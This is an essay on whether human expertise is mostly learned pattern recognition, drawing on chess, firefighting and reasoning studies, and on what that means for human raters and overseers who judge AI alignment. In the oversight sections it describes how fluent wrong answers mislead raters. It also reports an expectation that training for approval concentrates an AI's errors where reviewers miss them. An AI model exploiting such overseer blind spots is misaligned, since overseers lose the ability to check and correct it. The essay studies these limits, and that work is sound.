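# Human Expertise as Pattern-Following, and What It Means for Judging Claims That AI Is Aligned

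## What is the deflationary view of human thinking, and why does it matter for AI alignment?

A deflationary view of human thinking explains abilities by simpler processes than people usually assume, such as learned patterns and routines. On this view, a doctor who diagnoses a patient at a glance is mainly recognising a case that resembles earlier ones. The view matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, because developers rely on human judgement to train and check their systems. If that judgement consists largely of learned patterns, it could be excellent on familiar material but poor on material that nobody has had the chance to learn.

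The difficulty already arises in ordinary rating work. For the Guardian report *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Varsha Bansal (2025) spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a firm whose staff rate the output of Google's AI products. One said she reads a prompt and two sample responses, chooses the response that better fits the guidelines, and rates it for any violations. Another said he had recently received queries on astrophysics and mathematics and was instructed to check the accuracy, although he had "no knowledge" of the subjects. Raters could once skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they lost that option in December 2024 and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that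 raters also judge style and format. That is a fair but partial answer, since someone who knows no astrophysics can still judge whether an answer is tidy.

But he has to tell a true answer from a false one by signs such as a confident tone, a plausible equation and the absence of obvious muddle. These are heuristics, quick rules of judgement that use part of the available information and are right often enough to be useful. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that non-experts can judge how far to trust a human expert from tone, confidence and crispness. It leaves open whether similar signs exist for AI models.

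Google also says that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models. Other developers do train on such judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large training collection of human and machine preferences between pairs of answers. It acknowledges that the annotators may not be experts in all the mathematics and coding problems they judged, and that some pairs were hard for anyone but a specialist to decide. Whichever answer the annotator picked went into the data as the better one.

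### A strong form and a moderate form

*Rethinking Intelligence*, a paper on the foundations of cognition, takes the strong form of the deflationary view. It argues that intelligence in both people and machines is best understood as pattern matching rather than abstract reasoning, and it explains language, planning and social reasoning by the retrieval and reuse of structural patterns. On this view, a mathematician checking a proof line by line is recognizing a long series of patterns.

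The moderate form holds that most skilled performance is recognition plus routine, and that people do reason slowly and deliberately, but less often than they suppose. Its best-known source is the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how people make decisions in aviation, nursing, the military and similar fields. The blog essay *Pattern machines that we don't understand* (2025) points out that Klein observed and talked to experts but did not measure or model their brains. His theory describes how experts reach decisions, and it can be right however their brains turn out to work.

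When recognition fails, the rater with the astrophysics question can stop, look things up and work through the algebra. According to the moderate form, this slow work uses a different ability, while according to the strong form it is more pattern-following, because there is no other kind of thinking. The strong form is hard to test, since a determined theorist can redescribe almost any piece of reasoning as a chain of patterns. But the worry about oversight requires only that most expert judgement is recognition.

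Neither form implies that human judgement is bad. Long division is a routine that children follow by rote, and it gives the right answer. Pattern matching can also do more than the word "only" suggests. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) sentences in which nonsense strings had replaced most of the content words. A model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". The question about a pattern-based skill is therefore where it works, and that depends on what the person or model using it had the chance to learn.

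### How human judgement gets into an AI system

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) assume that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, so they treat alignment as a learning problem. Developers ask people many questions about whether one action or outcome is better than another, train a model on the answers, and then optimise the AI system to do well according to that model.

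Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant version of this idea, trains a model to produce outputs that human raters are predicted to prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several people judged the same output, the developers combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule. They use the result to build a reward model, which predicts human ratings and can score any output, including ones no person has seen. Finally, they adjust the AI system to produce outputs the reward model scores highly. Some related methods skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' preferences.

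RLHF is only one of the ways human judgement enters alignment training. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find it at every stage, from selecting data to auditing finished systems and supervising AI agents at work. Even where a model does the checking, people chose its instructions or its training examples. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". An overseer is a person or model whose verdicts are used to train or check an AI system.

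Averaging many judgements reduces an overseer's random errors, which vary from one judgement to the next, but not systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time. Suppose that 101 raters vote independently between a right answer and a wrong one, and that each has a 0.6 probability of picking the right one. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose the wrong answer is more fluent, and this lowers each rater's probability of picking the right one to 0.4. The majority will then be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and adding raters will make a wrong majority more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for long answers among the common sources of error in preference data.

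Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers correctly judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. AISI describes the general idea as reducing a hard question to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, an AI assistant might point out flaws in an answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or machine judge decides between them. The judge may recognise a decisive objection when a debater raises it, even if the judge could never have found it alone.

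### Instrument, target and benchmark

Discussions of whether human judgement is "good enough" for alignment tend to run together some quite different jobs that it does.

When a rater checks whether a proof is valid, human judgement is a measuring instrument. The proof is valid or invalid whatever the rater thinks, so the rater can be wrong, and in principle somebody can find out how often and in which direction. AISI takes this view in its agenda, where it assumes that an AI's outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory, even if it isn't immediately visible.

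Human judgement about what an AI system should want may serve as the alignment target, which is whatever developers are trying to align the system to. People are then the only source of correct answers, so it is much less clear what would count as a mistake. Irving and Askell define human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, suitably corrected by reflection and taking account of differences between groups. The corrected answer is the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and an awareness of their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubt that it is well defined for real people, and a deflationary account gives more reason for doubt. If people's choices come from learned patterns triggered by context, there may be no settled set of values for reflection to uncover.

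A single rating can reflect both facts about the world and facts about people. Irving and Askell's examples of statements that people might mark as "better" include "rain falls from clouds" and "many people dislike rain", and a model trained on such marks gets no labels to distinguish statements about the weather from statements about people. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues therefore ask separately what the target of alignment is and what human feedback signals measure.

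Coyne draws a related distinction from the developers' side, between three roles that raters may have. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, supply independent evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how the system should behave. The role affects how developers should interpret disagreement. If raters are providing evidence about whether an answer is true, disagreement among them suggests that some are wrong. If they are representing the public, disagreement is to be expected, and a developer who discards the outliers is ignoring people entitled to a say in the decision.

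People also use human thinking as a benchmark for AI reasoning. Critics who say that LLMs merely match patterns usually assume that people do something better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, dispute this for everyday causal reasoning, where they find that pattern matching describes both people and LLMs better than abstract models of the world do. Tremblay (2026), in *Shared Minds*, a review of work in cognitive science and AI, likewise challenges the distinction between genuine human understanding and mere machine pattern matching. The position paper *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* makes a practical case for systems that reason as their users do, arguing that people find such systems easier to understand and trust. But matching human reasoning would be weak evidence that an AI is safe, because an AI that reasoned exactly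 as its overseer does would presumably share the overseer's blind spots.

### The argument against taking oversight on trust

Put together, these ideas yield a short argument about human judgement as an instrument:

1. Much expertise is learned pattern-following.
2. Skill of that kind is reliable only where people acquired it with good feedback.
3. Overseeing advanced AI falls largely outside those conditions.

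Therefore nobody can simply assume that human oversight is a reliable standard for alignment.

"Good feedback" means that people find out, soon and clearly, whether they were right. It helps only in what psychologists call a high-validity environment, where observable cues are stably related to outcomes, so that there is something to learn. A nurse who suspects an infection in the morning may have the laboratory result by evening. The GlobalLogic raters in Bansal's report got no such feedback. One said that they did not know how their ratings were being used or for what purpose. They heard only the opinions of other raters, and when two of them disagreed they held a meeting at which, by her account, the more domineering one bullied the other into changing the answer. A rater can learn from such meetings how to agree with colleagues, but it is hard to see how anyone would learn a subject like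 astrophysics from them.

Better working conditions would remove some of that trouble, but a deeper problem would remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can judge some things well without clear criteria. They easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Judging whether a powerful AI is safe is harder, because researchers cannot put the system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Instead, they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or readings of the model's internal states, and then judge how much these reveal. In physics, bad judgements of this sort get corrected over time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed in a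 luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiment and then special relativity forced them to give it up. With AI, an over-optimistic judgement could put a misaligned system into use before anyone caught the mistake.

They discuss using AI agents to do alignment research, which is close to the hardest case for oversight. Many other cases are easier. For example, a rater can check an AI's summary of a meeting against the notes. The word "largely" therefore matters a good deal in the claim about overseeing advanced AI, and how much of oversight it covers will change as systems improve. Scalable oversight is meant to make that claim false by turning questions outside people's competence into questions within it.

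The conclusion is only that the reliability of human oversight has to be shown, not that oversight fails. This matters a great deal for alignment claims, which are statements that an AI system has, or reliably acts on, the intended aims, because people usually support them with human verdicts. One reply is that the need for vigilant overseers will fade as training on human preferences makes AI systems better aligned. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) answers that safety frameworks and regulations require human oversight now, and that the reply depends on users' preferences being a reliable guide to the quality of oversight. If those preferences are faulty, the training that was supposed to make oversight unnecessary will be faulty too.

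Each step needs different evidence. To find out how much expertise is pattern-following, experimenters need to separate recognition from deliberate reasoning. Skill that relies on recognition should mostly survive when experts have little time to think, and mostly disappear when experimenters scramble the material to remove familiar patterns. Skill that relies on deliberate reasoning should do the opposite.

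Testing the claim about feedback requires comparing the track records of professionals who soon learn how their judgements turned out with those of professionals who learn late or never. It also matters whether people become less confident when they face unfamiliar problems. Irving and Askell are somewhat reassured that inaction is usually a safe fallback, since a decision that might be catastrophic can wait for more information. However, this fallback depends on somebody recognising that the decision should wait.

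It is hard to test whether overseeing AI falls outside the conditions for reliable skill, because the experimenter must know the right answer to score an overseer, and nobody knows it in the cases of most concern. Researchers can instead use questions that they know the answers to but that the overseer could not settle unaided. They can then measure how often people judge correctly on their own, with an AI assistant, or after a debate. If accuracy stayed poor with every kind of help, that would strongly support the claim that overseeing AI falls outside those conditions, at least for the tasks tested. If help brought accuracy close to that of a real expert, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

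Oversight could still work even if all three premises are true, provided that people's errors are mostly random or someone designs a procedure to tolerate them. Researchers therefore need to measure the direction of people's errors as well as their number, and how training affects those errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect that training an AI for human approval will concentrate its remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, reviewers' error rate measured before training will understate the rate afterwards.

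## How much of expert skill is learned pattern recognition?

Psychologists have studied expertise more closely in chess than in almost any other field, partly because ratings make it easy to tell how good a player is. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no gross differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they searched. If anything, masters considered slightly fewer moves, but they looked at good ones, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad moves.

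Chess masters stood out on a memory task. After viewing a position for five seconds or less, de Groot's strongest players could put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back on the right squares, while players below master level did much worse. Chase and Simon repeated the task with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters arranged the same pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The master's advantage vanished, so the master did not simply have a better memory.

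Their explanation was that the master remembers groups of pieces. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once, but a familiar group can count as one item, much as "BBC" is one item to a British reader and three to someone who has never heard of it. Such a group, stored and recalled as a unit, is called a chunk. With room for about five chunks of four or five pieces each, a player could remember 20 pieces or more.

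Chase and Simon filmed the players and timed the gaps between pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a version of the task where players could look back at the original board, pieces placed after a single glance seldom came more than two seconds apart, so they treated a longer pause as the boundary between chunks. When they tested nine further positions, the master recognised four from published games within a second, yet he recalled these hardly better than the rest (83 per cent against 79). His advantage seems to have come from familiar fragments, which turn up in many games, rather than from memorised whole positions.

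Experts keep a small advantage on random material, although textbooks went on to report that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, the probability of the strongest group winning at least 12 would be about 0.0017. The exception was the original 1973 study, which had three players. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, recall about one more piece from a random board and about five more from a real game.

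The correction supports the theory, because a player who knows more chunks will more often find one by accident on a random board. A computer simulation of chunk learning reproduced the effect. Gobet and Simon also checked whether masters were just guessing more freely, and found that they placed no more wrong pieces than weaker players. Later work extended the idea of a chunk with template theory, in which players also store larger structures with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. *Expert Memory* compares four theories of how chess players remember positions, and finds that the original chunking theory fits most of the data and that template theory fits best.

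Expert chess players can recall a position after seeing it for only five seconds, but they mostly lose this ability when the pieces are scrambled, as we would expect if they rely on recognizing familiar patterns. Remembering positions is different from choosing moves, but Chase and Simon proposed that familiar patterns also bring good moves to mind, so that a player comes to see at a glance what he once had to work out by slow deduction. This fits de Groot's finding about good candidate moves, but it is still an inference, because a superb memory for positions could be a by-product of years spent calculating.

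### Decisions at a fire

Gary Klein reached a similar view in the 1980s, when he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions they had made on the job with no time to calculate. The commanders usually described thinking of one course of action and taking it. The researchers had expected time pressure to limit them to comparing two options.

Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. A commander arrives at a fire and recognises it as a familiar kind. He then knows which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people usually do about it. He imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular building, and if he foresees no problem, he gives the order. If he does foresee one, he modifies the plan, and if he can't fix it he turns to the next plan that comes to mind. He takes the first plan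 that seems good enough, without comparing options to find the best one. If events then go against his expectations, he reconsiders what kind of fire he is dealing with.

In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it didn't die down as a small kitchen fire should. The living room was also hotter than he expected, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in a basement beneath them. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein thought the fire had failed to match any pattern the lieutenant knew, and that he had reacted to the mismatch before he could explain it.

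Interviews are fairly weak evidence about mental processes, since a commander may compare options too quickly to notice, or tidy up the story later. The model also includes more than recognition, because a commander who imagines how a plan would unfold is reasoning about a building he may never have entered. Whether the plan he recognises is the right one depends on what his experience has taught him.

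The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, writing with his brother Stuart, played down deliberate reasoning more than Klein did. On their account, beginners follow explicit rules but rely on them less as they improve, until they respond to a situation as a whole. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, identify this holistic understanding as characteristic of expert intuition in the Dreyfus theory. Herbert Simon, Chase's co-author, thought that recognising stored patterns was enough to explain it. Dreyfus disagreed, and the two argued bitterly over whether artificial intelligence was possible at all. Yet they agreed that expert intuition is fast, takes long practice and rests on perception. Dreyfus played down only the role of reasoning, and thought that experts who fall back on rules usually perform worse than they could without them.

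### Everyday reasoning in people and models

Chess masters and fire commanders have had years to build up their patterns, but the strong form of the deflationary view covers everyone's thinking, even about problems that seem to call for a little logic. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this with 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects. Each had a blank and two possible completions, so guessing would be right about half the time. Some problems asked for an outcome and others for a cause. The 142 participants, recruited online, answered 55 problems each, and the experimenters gave the same set of problems to 46 language models.

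People averaged 0.71, which is low for questions about everyday actions such as turning around and knocking over glasses. Small changes in wording often determined whether an answer was right. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, people and models correctly say that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, they tend to give the same answer, although nothing is heating it. Both also do well at inferring that Ali must be behind a wagon if it moves when Ali pushes on it, but they go wrong when Ali pushes while sitting in the wagon.

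Studdiford and Lupyan illustrate their idea with two problems about direction. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant must say whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. The other replaces Chicago with a painting. The answer to both is "north", because turning on the spot doesn't move anything. Someone using an abstract model of space would ignore what the landmark was and find the problems equally easy, whereas someone matching patterns would respond to the whole scene. "Chicago" suggests a map, on which north stays where it is, while "painting" suggests a room, where people usually think in terms of in front and behind, which do swap when someone turns around.

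The illustration is nice, but the data behind it are not very strong. People averaged 0.64 on compass problems with distant landmarks and 0.58 on those with nearby objects, and the confidence intervals overlap. People also did worse with nearby objects on questions about in front and behind, at 0.67 against 0.75, although one would expect nearby objects to be easier for those questions.

Better evidence comes from a further set of problems in which only the object changed. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly say that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1 per cent give the corresponding answer for stew. No physical difference between coffee and stew could justify this. A sceptic might reply that a story mentioning a stew and then a stove is probably about heating the stew, which would make some of the "errors" reasonable. The experimenters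 accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only which completion was more likely. Even if the sceptic is right, people's answers would still depend on what they know about stew, as the pattern-matching view predicts.

Inattention is a less likely explanation. The experimenters repeated the test with a second group, whose size the paper gives as 70 in some places and 49 in another. They then showed participants the problems they had missed again and asked them to justify their answers. People tended to repeat their errors and often defended them. The experimenters estimated that getting a problem wrong once made a person about 3.8 times as likely to get it wrong again.

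The models made mistakes similar to people's. Across the categories of problem, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model that averaged only 0.61. The best scorers, DeepSeek-R1 at 0.90 and GPT-5.2 at 0.87, beat the human participants but resembled them less, because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that people more often got wrong, which hints that the same problems were difficult for both.

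### What the experiments inside models can show

Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, so Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside the models. They studied attention heads, though they call them "neurons". Attention heads let a language model draw on earlier words as it processes later ones. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the correct answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". Three other variants changed only an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.

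They then ran the model on the original problem while replacing a single head's activity with its activity on one of the variants, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between the two answers. They counted a head as content-sensitive if activity from the variant with the irrelevant change had the larger effect, and as abstraction-sensitive if activity from the variant with the changed relation did. The models had heads of both kinds.

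The activity of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get right. The experimenters then switched heads off by setting their output to zero. The model's answers quickly became less like people's when they switched off content-sensitive heads. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads made less difference than switching off heads at random. The result held when they combined data from 15 models.

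All of these interventions were done on language models. The idea that people rely on a similar mechanism is an inference from their similar errors, and Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they cannot probe human representations directly. Removing the content-sensitive heads made the models resemble people less, but part of that change may have come from general damage. The removal also reduced the models' accuracy, and the heads tended to sit in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that comes after.

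The behavioural findings are better supported, but they concern ordinary people answering quick questions. They don't show that an engineer checking a bridge design would be confused by a change of place names.

### How far pattern matching can go

The nonsense-word experiments of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas are a good answer to a common objection to the strong form, that pattern matching is too weak to explain intelligent behaviour. In one experiment, they used nonsense words to disguise a sports article published the same day, so it could not have been in any model's training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the details that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards and was getting a one-year deal for $12 million, but it named the wrong teams.

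Another test used a recent online post in which someone asked whether a Dutch bacon product was safe to eat raw. Given the post with its words disguised, an OpenAI model produced a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat. When the experimenters restored one word, "Netherlands", it produced a question about Dutch smoked beef. The model evidently wasn't looking up a stored sentence. Each familiar pattern narrows down what the others could mean, and enough of them together leave few possible interpretations. A doctor putting together several vague symptoms might be doing something similar.

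This shows that pattern matching could do a great deal, but not that people think this way. People seem to be much worse than models at recovering the disguised texts. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas do offer some evidence about people, though, from tests in which adults knew a rule but didn't always follow it. Nearly all the adults could define an even number, yet many mistook numbers like 798 for odd ones. Some participants also said correctly what a triangle was but left out triangles with three unequal sides when asked to pick out all the triangles.

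Mathematics and science seem to be a problem for this view, because people sometimes reason rigorously for pages at a time. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas suggest that notation, diagrams and language itself extend what a pattern-matching mind can do. Someone doing long division needs to recognise only one small step at a time, because the layout on the page keeps track of the rest. This plausibly explains how a pattern-matching mind could produce a proof, but it also makes the strong form of the view sound much less deflating. If the written procedure works for any numbers, the person and the page together are doing abstract reasoning, even if the person's brain is only matching patterns.

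### The case for deliberate reasoning

Chess players think ahead. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes how a player thinks of some candidate moves, imagines each one along with the opponent's replies and the replies to those, evaluates the resulting positions, and then chooses. De Groot did not find that masters search more deeply, but this may be because chess is so complex that planning depth is hard to measure.

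For that reason van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. They fitted a computer model to people's moves to estimate how far ahead they were planning, and found that players planned further ahead as they got better. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, consider this an important contribution to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognition or from search. But it doesn't settle the debate in favour of search. A SciTechDaily summary of the results attributes the better planning to faster and more accurate pattern recognition. Seeing the position quickly presumably leaves a player more time and attention for looking ahead.

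Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that human thinking is most distinctive when people form a theory that goes beyond the available evidence and then act to produce new evidence. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The Wright brothers also studied birds, but to learn how flight worked. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. Their measurements showed that the lift figures they had taken from the aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal were too high.

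LeConte's argument extrapolates from a familiar pattern, but the Wrights' work is hard to describe as recognition because they had never seen a working aeroplane. This is only one case, and Felin and Holweg admit that they picked it because the unlikely belief turned out to be true. It shows that people can reason from a causal theory, but not that most experts spend much of their working day doing so. Felin and Holweg also say that AI lacks this ability. Recent progress has made that claim out of date, but their account of the Wright brothers doesn't depend on it.

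Another reply is that people do make the errors Studdiford and Lupyan found, but might still have a perfectly good abstract model of space and fail to use it in a quick online task. This reply relies on a distinction, which Studdiford and Lupyan credit to the psychologist Chaz Firestone, between competence (what a system knows or is able to do) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. Studdiford and Lupyan respond that the errors are too consistent and predictable to be lapses. That rules out random slips, but a limit on performance can be consistent too. Someone who understands multiplication completely but can't keep many digits in mind will reliably get longer problems wrong in mental arithmetic. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that people can step back and see their mistake, so the participants' competence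 is not really in dispute.

The resource-rational view explains more fully where such errors come from. On this view, people do reason from models of the world, but they make sensible use of approximations because their time, memory and computing power are limited. Some of the best evidence comes from *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people think about games they have never played. In one experiment, 238 people each read the rules of some of 121 board games and estimated the chances of a first-player win and of a draw.

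A simple computer model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's average estimates, close to the ceiling of about 82 per cent set by noise in the data. The model simulates about six complete games, looking only one move ahead at each turn and favouring moves that help the player or block the opponent. A model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for 65 per cent, and one that moved at random for 47 per cent. People seem to run a shallow simulation that takes little effort and is roughly right. Most of the games were new to them, so they could not have been recalling how such games usually end. But the games were variations on noughts and crosses, so familiar ideas such as blocking a line would carry over.

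The resource-rational view has more trouble explaining the difference between the coffee and the stew. Working out what happens to stew on a table takes no more time or memory than doing the same for coffee, so limited resources alone don't explain why people get one right and the other wrong. A defender could say that the content determines which scene a person imagines, and that the person then reasons sensibly about the wrong scene. That seems plausible, but it makes the reasoning depend on an earlier act of recognition. Giving people more time, or a reward for accuracy, would help test the view. It would gain support if the gap between coffee and stew closed, but if people went on defending their answers, that would look more like pattern matching.

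### Which form the evidence supports

On balance, the evidence supports the moderate form of the deflationary view, which leaves room for deliberate reasoning alongside recognition. The best evidence for the role of recognition comes from chess, and the evidence from fire commanders suggests that it extends to working life. But chess players plan further ahead as they improve, commanders test their plans in imagination, and people can make sensible judgements about games they have only just heard of. The strong form could still be true of the underlying mechanisms. At present, its most direct evidence comes from language models, and its defenders explain human mathematics by appealing to tools that let people do more than unaided pattern matching would allow.

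Nobody has a good figure for how much of expertise is recognition, and there may not be a single figure, since a radiologist reading a routine scan and a mathematician stuck on a proof are doing such different things. Recognition and deliberate thought are also hard to separate. A chess player searches through moves that recognition has suggested, and a fire commander mentally tests a plan that came to mind because the fire looked familiar. An expert who stops to think about an AI system's work will probably also start with the possible faults that past experience brings to mind. Careful thought can rule some of those out, but it may never identify a fault unlike any the expert has seen before.

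## When is expert judgement reliable, and can experts tell?

An expert who relies on recognition can only be as good as the patterns they have learned from past cases, and some occupations allow far better learning than others. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman tried to work out which ones do. Klein admired the intuition of the fire commanders he studied, while Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree on many issues but found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

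Expert judgement is reliable only in a high-validity environment, one with reliable cues. A burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, even if the fire commander can't list them. Public information gives almost no sign of where a share price will go next, because traders who spotted such a sign would already have moved the price. A valid environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but their skill at finding favourable bets pays off over many games.

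The expert must also have had the chance to learn the cues, through long practice with good feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the psychologist Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease, so his record would have looked superb. Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked".

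The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the experts failed because history on that scale is too complex to predict. They may well be right, but this explanation risks being circular if the main evidence that an environment is unpredictable is that experts fail in it. The statistical work described below avoids this problem by measuring how predictable an environment is without relying on the experts.

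### The same expert, good at one task and poor at another

In 1992 James Shanteau sorted occupations by how well their experienced members perform. The good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and the poor performers included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use weather forecasters to show what makes expert judgement reliable. When American forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rained about 90 per cent of the time. They practise every day, have reliable cues such as changes in air pressure, and learn within 24 hours whether they were right. A clinical psychologist, by contrast, may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct.

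Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. Auditors can be expert with hard figures, such as money owed by customers, but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters do better with rain and temperature than with hail. A financial analyst may accurately judge a firm's commercial prospects but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in professional life. Someone's credentials are therefore a poor guide to whether to trust them on a particular task, especially a new one that only resembles those they trained on.

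Even good conditions don't guarantee skill. The course text *Expertise* cites an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991), in which 72 MBA students made 20 successive bids for an imaginary company and saw the result of each. The company is worth more to the buyer than to the seller, but only the seller knows its value, so a seller who accepts a bid is usually selling something worth less than the bidder hoped. Every positive bid loses money on average, so the best bid is zero. Five of the 72 students worked this out. The text treats the experiment as meeting the conditions for expertise. That seems generous, because although the feedback was immediate, a bad bid still made a profit some of the time, so any single result could easily mislead.

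### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He interviewed each one, watched the field tests and felt sure he could tell how the candidate would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he was just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the "illusion of validity".

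People's confidence in a judgement depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and consistent evidence can still be weak. An interviewer who reads a glowing reference and then hears the candidate repeat its contents has two pieces of evidence that agree, but barely more information than one would provide. Redundant, weak evidence therefore tends to make people overconfident. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90 per cent confident in a prediction are typically right about 70 per cent of the time.

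Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are exceptions, so confidence can be informative where people have had good feedback about it. Klein also pointed out that engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse questions outside their field, and that good physicians notice when a case fits no familiar category. That seems to conflict with Kahneman's experience in the army. Kahneman and Klein reconcile the two by saying that experts are often good at noticing when a situation is odd but bad at telling which of their own hunches come from skill, because a hunch based on long experience feels the same as one based on a crude heuristic.

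This matters for oversight because an AI system's mistake may have the usual features of a correct answer, in which case nothing about it will strike the reviewer as unusual. The reviewer would have to check the answer deliberately, and people often skip checks even when they are easy. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of students at top American universities, and up to 90 per cent elsewhere, say that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, and adding up the two prices would show them their mistake.

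### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

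Later work supports Meehl, though less dramatically than people sometimes suggest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, formulas did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians did better in eight, and 65 showed no real difference. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it costs almost nothing to run, though an administrator who has no formula could reasonably take some comfort from those 65 studies.

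The most useful explanation of these results, from Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), is that people are good at choosing which cues to look at but bad at combining them. Dawes cites a study in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and recorded a set of features and an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

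Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. (A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation.) When Dawes put test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college on a common scale and simply added them, the total correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings.

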